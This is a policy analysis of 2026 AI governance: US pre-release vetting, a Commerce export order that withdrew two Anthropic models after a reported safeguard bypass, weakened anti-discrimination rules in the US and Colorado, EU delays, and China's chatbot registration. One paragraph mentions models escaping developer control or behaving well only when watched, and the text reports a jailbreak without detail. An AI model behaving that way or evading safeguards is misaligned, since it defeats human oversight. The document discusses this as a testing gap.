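The framework exempts open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), published after the August meeting. The exemption leaves a large gap in a hacking test, because a developer cannot recall an open model after release, while it can block a criminal's account on a closed one.

The exemption makes more sense as a response to competition. Chinese companies make many of the leading open models and would be very unlikely to submit them to the NSA, so a review of open models would mainly slow American ones. But the same reasoning applies to closed models, which the administration reviews anyway. The senators warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push customers toward Chinese ones.

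The test is also much narrower than the reports that Biden's order required.

| Danger | Reports under the 2023 order | Review under the 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Yes | Yes, if the developer takes part |
| Help with biological weapons | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Self-replication | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Discriminatory answers | Possibly, depending on NIST's guidance | Not mentioned |
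| Harm to children who use the model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

"Not mentioned" refers to Section 3 of the 2026 order. The secret framework may go further, and CAISI can test for biological and chemical dangers under separate agreements. Neither order required developers to test how their models affect children. Revoking Biden's order changed less on discrimination than it might suggest. The order's definition of red-teaming included searching for discriminatory answers, but the first results companies had to report did not include them. The order dealt with bias mainly by directing agencies to enforce existing law and write guidance.

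Loss of control is the more serious omission. The hacking test is partly relevant, because a model that tried to escape its developer's computers would probably need to exploit software flaws. But the test measures what a model can do when asked to hack. Testers would need different experiments to find out whether a model might hack unasked, or behave well only while it believes it is being watched.

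Voluntary audits might cover some of this. On December 4, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that, according to the White House, American AI companies had promised to set minimum oversight standards by January 31, 2027, and to hire an outside auditor to check the safety of their models. If the companies write the standards themselves, they can decide how much the auditor examines.

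### A narrower purpose

Federal legal requirements for testing are looser than they were in 2024, when developers had to report certain results. No general federal rule has replaced that duty. In practice, however, the government has gained influence over hacking risks. It can now examine a covered model before release and help choose the first users, and it has delayed a public launch by OpenAI. Biden's order provided for none of this. The main change is in the purpose of testing, which has shifted from a broad inquiry into dangerous abilities to a security review centered on hacking.

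Relative burden explains only part of this change. A review that delays releases slows American companies but not Chinese ones, so a government concerned only with its lead would not have created one. The new AI models made the danger to American networks much more obvious. In the terms of the earlier model, the direct benefit of testing rose enough to outweigh the burden on home developers. Concern about that burden still influenced the details, most clearly when Trump rejected the May draft.

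Governments seem likely to next add tests that they can justify as a defense against a rival. American officials who fear a Chinese cyberattack can make that case for testing whether a model helps with hacking, and they could argue similarly for testing whether it helps with biological weapons. Tests for discrimination or harm to children burden the same American companies but don't protect against China, so their supporters have to justify them on domestic grounds.

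## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

Trump's order of June 2 kept federal testing of new models voluntary. But on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the American company Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most capable models, which it had just released. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it had to withdraw both models for everyone. This was the first export control to target specific AI models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026).

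The order is hard to classify. Lutnick used a security power, but did so after a report that a product's safeguards had failed, and the affected developer was American.

### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. It released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners for cyberdefense. The government issued the export order after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

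| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon tells the administration about its researchers' finding |
| June 12 | Lutnick imposes the license requirement; Anthropic withdraws both models |
| June 23 | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
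| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also contacted the administration.

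Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

### How a letter can control one company's product

American export controls apply to some transfers within the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A company in California may need a license before a Chinese engineer on its staff can study controlled chip designs. US citizens and permanent residents are exempt. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, including people the company might have needed to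 fix the reported problem.

BIS usually introduces controls by publishing a rule. It can also send one company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment. Commerce has often used these private letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national.

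He relied on two provisions. Under an export regulation, Commerce can require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act also allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the military intelligence finding some factual basis. But the law firm knew of no precedent for using such a finding to require licenses for foreigners from every country.

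The legal case is weakest in its claim that using a model amounts to receiving it. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's weights. BIS's earlier opinions that remote computing is not an export also weaken Commerce's case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* predicts that Commerce will reply that a user could distill the model from its answers. It objects that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

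Lawyers disagreed about how serious these problems were. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the government's authority at least plausible. He argued that a model's answer might itself count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build something already under export control, such as certain tools for cyberattacks. That argument supports blocking dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, read the letter after Bloomberg published it and concluded that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. Anthropic could not have tested that reading without risking prosecution.

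A company in this position has little legal protection. It can apply for a license or appeal to the head of BIS, but a control normally stays in force during an appeal. In this case the head of BIS would have been reviewing his own boss's decision. Congress has also exempted export controls from most ordinary rules on court review of agency decisions, so a challenger generally has to argue that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

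Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, made the argument about statutory powers. It said losing Fable 5 had caused its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week after the company sued.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, questioned the procedure behind the order. They asked whether Lutnick had complied with the law on emerging technology, which provides for consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology for control. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade Commerce to lift the restriction.

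### The dispute over the danger

In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain or use the models. Other officials focused on Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the company had refused to fix the fault and had prioritized keeping a consumer product on sale over safety. He denied that the order was related to Anthropic's earlier fight with the Pentagon over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

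Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that no developer could yet make safeguards impossible to bypass. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew models over faults like this one, new releases would stop across the industry. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a law to set out a fair and transparent process. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

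Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found during Amazon's research. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI, so the order would not have kept this ability from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. More than 100 security experts and company leaders asked the administration to lift the order. They said it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026).

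An administration official told Axios that no rival model reached the level of Mythos. Both this claim and Anthropic's could be true, because Anthropic compared what the reported bypass had drawn out of Fable 5 with what other models could do, while the official compared the models' full abilities. The official's point justifies the order only if a narrow failure of the safeguards was a sign that a much broader one was likely. Neither Lutnick nor the White House published evidence on whether it was.

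The bypass also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never offered to the public. Suspected Chinese access may explain it. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the bypass and the export controls. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of Mythos users the government had already approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied having such ties. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable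 5 came out.

Many policy critics accepted that the danger might be real but objected to how the government handled it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that Anthropic had no way to know the rule in advance and that companies with comparable models had not received such a letter. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, thought advanced models needed regulation but called this attempt reactive and chaotic. Interviewed by Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod*, he contrasted the ban on Canadians using the models with the loopholes that let chips reach China. Senators still called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" in an August letter released by Sen. Schiff's office (2026).

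Foreign competitors saw an opportunity to promote their own models. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China's Z.ai released its open GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and described it as available without borders. Z.ai must have built the model long before, so the order affected at most the timing and marketing of the release. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its own model as free from the risk of export controls.

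### What Anthropic agreed to

The government first restored Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees to use it, and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. He noted in the letter that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and model releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until July 1.

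Lutnick's letter of June 30 contained three promises by Anthropic, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. The company would actively look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a newly trained filter that the company says stops the reported bypass more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. When a future model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards. It will also provide staff and computing power for joint research, warn officials about serious new bypasses, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others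 to draft a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is.

Lutnick withdrew the license requirement completely, so these promises are not license conditions. The government's main leverage is probably that it could send another letter. Refusing early access to government testers is now harder for Anthropic than the word "voluntary" in Trump's order implies.

### Comparison with a safety recall

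Anthropic described the order as a recall. It affected customers like one, because they lost a product they were already using over a reported fault. The order differed from a forced car recall in most other ways.

| | Forced car recall | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | A defect makes the car unsafe | Foreign military intelligence might obtain or use the models |
| Evidence | Regulators make their case public | The government published none |
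| Procedure | The manufacturer can answer before the final decision | The order took effect on receipt, after less than a day of talks |
| Who is protected | Drivers and everyone else on the road | The United States, against foreign users |
| Remedy | The manufacturer fixes the defect | The company satisfies Commerce |

Car recalls can take months, which would be too slow for a model that was helping people attack banks. But under American food law, the Food and Drug Administration can order a company to stop distributing dangerous food at once, and must then offer it a hearing within two days. Lutnick's order contained no similar guarantee.

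Judged by whom it protects, the order was a security rule. Its limits on access show this most clearly. Its terms would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5 but barred a Canadian hospital from using it, whereas a rule meant to protect the public from a faulty product would have covered both. Mythos 5 also returned before Fable 5, which suggests that officials cared more about who had access than about how well the safeguards worked. The order did also remove a possible danger to the public, because Anthropic had to cut off everyone.

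The reports of suspected Chinese access are better evidence that rivalry mattered than the order's legal grounds are, though the reports come from unnamed sources. Export law required Lutnick to identify a foreign danger, and no federal statute let him withdraw an AI model simply because it was unsafe. An official worried mainly about criminals attacking American banks might have written the same letter.

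Relative burden alone would not have predicted the order. Anthropic already prohibited use from China, so the order added little to the burden on Chinese developers, while Anthropic lost its best product for more than two weeks. Weeks earlier, Trump had rejected a 90-day government review because he did not want to slow American companies. When officials came to see foreign access as the danger, they imposed a much heavier burden within a day, which fits the theory of securitization.

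Hostility toward Anthropic may have made that easier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the episode vindicated the Pentagon's decision to stop working with the company. But hostility cannot explain why the government also asked OpenAI, with which it had no comparable feud, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

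## Consumer and civil-rights protections

Officials used a security law to take Fable 5 off the market within a day, but rules that protect job applicants, borrowers and consumers from AI systems mostly became looser. Since January 2025, US federal agencies have withdrawn advice on how discrimination and credit law apply to AI, Colorado has replaced its AI Act with a weaker law, and the European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. The Trump administration often cited an AI race as a reason for loosening rules, but its formal documents rarely mention China and rely on cost, complexity and objections to "ideological bias" at least as much as on the race.

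### Hiring and credit

American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating people worse because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means disproportionately harming a protected group through a neutral-looking practice that the employer cannot justify, regardless of intent. Many complaints about AI concern disparate impact, because a program that ranks applicants by home address can screen out Black applicants without processing their race.

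In May 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, advised employers to check AI tools for disparate impact. It endorsed a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a program accepts 60 percent of men and 42 percent of women, the women's rate is only 70 percent of the men's, and the employer should look into it.

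The EEOC took this advice off its website soon after Trump returned to office, along with documents on disability and on wearable monitors. The Labor Department removed its own AI advice on wage law, worker well-being and federal contractors, as Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) recounts. The removals followed Trump's January 2025 order on AI, which told agencies to suspend Biden-era measures that conflicted with a policy of "global AI dominance". The order also called for AI systems free of ideological bias.

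The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. One had told lenders they must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when a complex algorithm made the decision. Another had applied credit-reporting law to the algorithmic scores that some employers buy about applicants and workers. The bureau explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it wanted guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens, and that other regulators already did much of the same work. It did not mention AI competition. The withdrawn documents also included two policies that let companies seek the bureau's assurance before trying new products, which an agency mainly interested in speeding up innovation would probably have kept.

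None of these withdrawals changed a statute, and the CFPB did not rule out reissuing some documents. Changes in enforcement went further. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies, as far as the law allowed, to stop pursuing disparate-impact cases, arguing that such liability undermines merit and equal treatment. That September the EEOC told its field offices to close pending disparate-impact complaints. It also cut the jobs of many statisticians and labor economists, whose work is critical to proving unintentional discrimination by AI, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

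The CFPB then changed its binding regulation on fair lending, which had recognized disparate impact under the name "effects test". According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule published in April 2026 removed the test, effective July 21. The bureau's legal justification is that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, but courts may read the act differently. The change applies to every lender, including those that use no AI.

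### The Federal Trade Commission's review

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and try to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the agency to check that investigations begun under Biden did not rest on legal theories that would impose such a burden.

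According to Inside Privacy, the first result came on December 22, 2025, when the FTC set aside a 2024 settlement with Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing assistant. The FTC had alleged that the tool let subscribers produce false customer reviews in bulk, and Rytr had agreed to stop offering a service for writing reviews.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* begins with the race for global dominance in AI, but most of its argument is legal. Although some Rytr users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, the original complaint did not allege that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any fraud. The two remaining commissioners argued that, by the complaint's logic, a maker of pencils or printers could be liable for a customer's false advertisement.

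The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had made the same objection when he dissented in the case in September 2024, ten months before the Action Plan. The race was therefore an occasion for him to act on a view he already held. The decision also did little for American AI capability, because the settlement had restricted only one use of one company's product.

The FTC has promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or exaggerate what their AI can do. On the day it released Rytr from the settlement, it also warned ten other companies about its rule on consumer reviews, Reed Smith notes.

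### Attempts to override state laws

With federal agencies doing less, state laws matter more, and the administration and its allies in Congress have repeatedly tried to block them. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters such as Ted Cruz argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China win the AI race. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans revived the idea in November. They could not get it into the annual defense bill.

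Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. He also complained that 50 sets of rules were hard for start-ups to follow and that some states made companies build ideological bias into their models. The only state law he cited was Colorado's, which he said might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

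A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order works indirectly. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws and deny certain leftover broadband funds to the states that have them. It also directs the federal communications and consumer-protection agencies to look for ways federal rules might already override state ones, and White House advisers to draft legislation.

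The advisers' draft became the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on March 20. It asks Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and not to create a new federal AI regulator. It would bar states from regulating AI development, partly because of its "foreign policy and national security implications", which makes security an argument for removing safety rules. It would also bar states from penalizing developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. States could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, decide where data centers go, and set rules for their own use of AI.

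Congress has not enacted the recommendations, and federal attempts to override state laws had produced no statute by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FTC published its statement on July 1, almost four months late, and only as a proposal. The FTC argues that if a state makes a developer alter a model's truthful answers, the developer may deceive its users, which federal law bans, so federal law should prevail. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

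The leading bill in Congress has moved in the states' favor. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their later FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published a revision that would preserve state laws that are more protective. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes broad preemption less likely.

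### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination in May 2024. It covered systems that make or substantially influence important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Those businesses also had to assess each system's impact every year, tell people when AI was involved, and let them correct errors and appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

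Governor Jared Polis signed it despite worrying about complex compliance duties and about judging AI systems by their results regardless of intent. He asked legislators to revise the law before it took effect in February 2026, but they could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that August they agreed only to delay the law until the end of June 2026, as Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) recounts. A working group then tried to reach a compromise. Meanwhile, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department sided with xAI.

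Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it. It requires documentation and disclosure when automated tools materially influence an important decision, and it gives the people affected certain rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). But it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, and the duty to assess impacts. Coloradans had been promised these protections but never received them, because the 2024 act never took effect. Under the new law, an applicant may learn that a program helped reject her, but the employer does not have to check beforehand whether the program is biased.

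Competition, mostly with other American states, influenced Colorado's rewrite. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes fears that the original law would be costly and that technology companies would avoid the state. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the rewrite to wider concern about overregulation, citing Trump's preemption campaign and the EU's agreement to delay its AI Act. European negotiators reached that agreement in May 2026, too late to have prompted Colorado's working group. Trump's campaign is the more plausible influence because it began earlier and was aimed directly at Colorado.

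### Europe's liability directive and high-risk rules

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI win compensation. Victims often cannot show what went wrong inside a system that someone else controls. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output.

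The Commission announced on February 11, 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October. Its official reason was that it saw no prospect of agreement between the European Parliament and member states. The Commission had already prepared its plan, and the proposal had made little progress in more than two years, but the announcement looked like a response to American pressure because US Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive AI regulation in Paris the same day. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Financial Times that the EU was cutting rules to become more competitive, and denied that it was yielding to Washington.

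The delay of the AI Act matters more, because the Act was already law. It treats AI as high-risk in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and requires risk management, human oversight and record keeping. These requirements were to apply to stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before then and moved the date to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

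Officials mainly argued that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The European bodies writing the standards had missed their 2025 deadline. The law, which Lewis Silkin (2026) calls the first formal set of amendments to the Act, also aims to simplify the rules and reduce the regulatory burden. The Commission presented it as part of a campaign to make European business more competitive. The Commission's original proposal would have started the duties sooner if the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, which give companies more certainty but may also give them more time than they need.

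The omnibus loosened some rules but added two banned practices, partly in response to sexual deepfakes, and expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it also gave companies more room to process sensitive personal data to detect bias. This could help them find discrimination but also weaken privacy somewhat.

### The stated reasons

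| Change | International competition | Other stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Employment guidance removed, early 2025 | "AI dominance" | Barriers to innovation; ideological bias |
| CFPB guidance withdrawn, May 2025 | None | Compliance cost; overlap between regulators |
| Effects test removed from credit rule, April 2026 | None | Reading of the statute |
| Rytr settlement set aside, December 2025 | Race for AI dominance | No violation of law; burden on innovation |
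| Ten-year moratorium, rejected July 2025 | China, in supporters' arguments | Patchwork of state laws |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | "Race with adversaries" | Patchwork; ideological bias |
| Preemption recommendations, March 2026 | Competitiveness and dominance | Burden; patchwork |
| Colorado's replacement law, May 2026 | None | Cost; complexity |
| EU liability directive withdrawn, 2025 | Competitiveness, according to Virkkunen | No prospect of agreement |
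| EU high-risk duties delayed, July 2026 | Competitiveness | Missing standards; burden; complexity |

Trump's December order, the March recommendations and the Rytr decision do not mention China by name. But in November 2025 Trump warned on social media that China would easily catch up if the United States did not adopt a single federal standard. *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, a supportive paper from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the policy as a way of competing with China in an "AI Cold War".

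Rivalry is most plausible as a motive for the preemption campaign, since state rules on AI development would fall on the companies that build frontier models. It poorly explains the retreat from disparate impact. Requiring a bank to check its loan decisions for bias does little to slow AI research, so loosening the rule would give little advantage over rivals. The administration also abandoned disparate impact in areas unrelated to AI, which suggests that it objected to the doctrine itself.

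Relative burden only partly explains the European delay. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, so American and Chinese developers get the same extra time as European ones. European companies may still benefit more, because many depend heavily on their home market.

### The case for loosening and the critics' answer

Defenders of these changes argue that the old rules were costly and vague, or repeated existing law. The complaint about vagueness has some merit. Agencies can write guidance without the public consultation that a regulation requires, yet a company that ignores the guidance risks an investigation. The CFPB cited an opinion suggesting that large banks would probably break the law by charging customers for certain account information, although the statute does not mention fees. Colorado's original act was similarly unclear, because a company could not easily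 predict what a court would accept as reasonable care.

The argument for withdrawing guidance because it duplicates the law is weaker. Withdrawing guidance that only repeats the law does little for an honest employer, who must still comply and now has less help doing so. If the guidance went beyond the law, people may have lost some protection in practice.

The CFPB also justified doing less by pointing to other enforcers, including the FTC, the Justice Department and the states. But the Justice Department was narrowing its own use of disparate impact, and the White House soon tried to override state AI laws. The bureau itself withdrew its interpretation of the states' authority to enforce federal consumer finance law.

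Critics add that disparate impact matters more when software makes the decision. A rejected applicant who must prove intent usually looks for a manager's remarks or a suspicious change of mind, but an algorithm may leave no such evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* identifies the lack of a traceable human decision as an obstacle for plaintiffs. EPIC objects that the Colorado rewrite removed important safety and testing requirements, which could have caught bias before anyone was harmed.

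Much of the older law survives. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still prohibits both intentional and disparate-impact discrimination in employment, and federal laws on age and disability still apply to AI tools. Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026, and New York City still requires bias audits. In Europe, the AI Act's earlier bans remain, as do data protection rights over automated decisions. A revised product liability directive, which covers software, applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. It allows claims for injury, property damage and lost data but not for discrimination, which the abandoned AI Liability Directive could have helped victims prove.

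Private plaintiffs can also bring cases that federal agencies no longer pursue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed older job applicants to join a nationwide age-discrimination case against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates. The plaintiffs' claim rests on disparate impact.

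## China's strict state-security controls and its promotion of AI

China tightened its control of public AI services while American agencies were withdrawing advice on AI and the European Union was delaying its rules for high-risk AI. Since September 2025, China has made companies label AI-generated content, raised fines for poor cybersecurity and restricted chatbots that act as companions. Over the same period, the government has spent heavily on spreading AI through the economy and kept research and most business use outside its main chatbot rules.

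The Chinese government closely controls the answers chatbots give the public but leaves companies much freer in how they build the models. This is almost the reverse of American policy, which Alanoca and Lévesque describe as a light touch at the surface and an iron grip at the core. China is more like the United States in its border controls, which limit which AI technology, companies and researchers can leave.

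### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so translators have to choose, and their choice can change what a rule seems to be for. One example is the national standard for public chatbots, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Its original English name was "basic security requirements." Translators at CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, changed "security" to "safety" because the standard mainly deals with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate sabotage. The standard also covers political speech, which neither English word suggests.

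In the Chinese policy texts that Guo and Zhang mapped, *anquan* had more connections than any other term. "Testing" (association score 0.226) and "rights and interests" (0.225) were almost as strongly associated with it as "stability" (0.242). Officials apparently use the word to mean more than political control.

Sorting the clauses of *anquan* rules by whom they protect avoids counting censorship as a safety measure, or bans on discrimination and protections for children as state security. This method requires a third category besides safety rules and security rules: political controls, which protect the ruling Communist Party from criticism and organized opposition.

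### How a company registers a public chatbot

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators used the same phrase in 2018 rules for blogs, forums and chat groups, and it is broad enough to cover most public chatbots.

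*Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies in practice file the algorithm with the central office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the generative AI service with its provincial office. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model only has to register the app locally.

To prepare its assessment, a provider checks its training data and its model against the national standard. Before collecting data from a source, it must examine a random sample and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, it samples the data again and applies the same limit. A provider that needs foreign training data must combine it with Chinese data.

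The provider then tests the model's answers, and at least 90 percent of those sampled must be free of 31 listed risks. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a library of at least 10,000 keywords. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or meant to draw out illegal content, but it must answer all others. Under a technical document from February 2024, on which the standard builds, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of one set of questions and no more than 5 percent of another. The second set included questions about China's political system and history, so a company could not pass by making its chatbot avoid politics.

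The 31 risks in the 2024 document reflect different aims. Eight concern content that breaches "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the government, violence and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals, such as loss of privacy. The other two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medical advice. Most of these risks would be familiar to a Western regulator, but a company probably has less to fear if its chatbot discriminates than if it insults the Party.

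The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it in the registration process, so companies have good reason to follow it. Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek, MiniMax and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft it. Their involvement may have kept the tests practical. The CSET translators doubt that officials can enforce the more demanding parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

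After launching a service, a provider that discovers illegal content must remove it, correct the model (for example, by retraining it), and report to the authorities. Inspectors can ask the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. Regulators can suspend the service, and they can also have foreign services blocked if those services don't comply.

Registration has not stopped companies from launching chatbots. Cui (2025) reported that the number of registered services rose from 64 at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later. By October 31, 2026, the number had reached 1,245, along with 955 apps built on registered models (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). Officials in Beijing have cut the average filing time to two months by guiding companies individually (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).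 The registration totals leave out companies that failed or gave up, and they don't show how much the others changed their models to pass.

### Labels, fines and companions

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which took effect on September 1, 2025, require two kinds of label. One is a label that users can see or hear, such as a notice at the start of a video. The other is hidden in the file's data and identifies the company that provided the AI service. Platforms such as video sites must check uploaded files for the hidden label and, if they find it, mark the content as AI-generated. If they find only other signs of AI, they must mark the content as suspected AI-generated content. Providers may give users content without the visible label, but they must then keep a record for at least six months.

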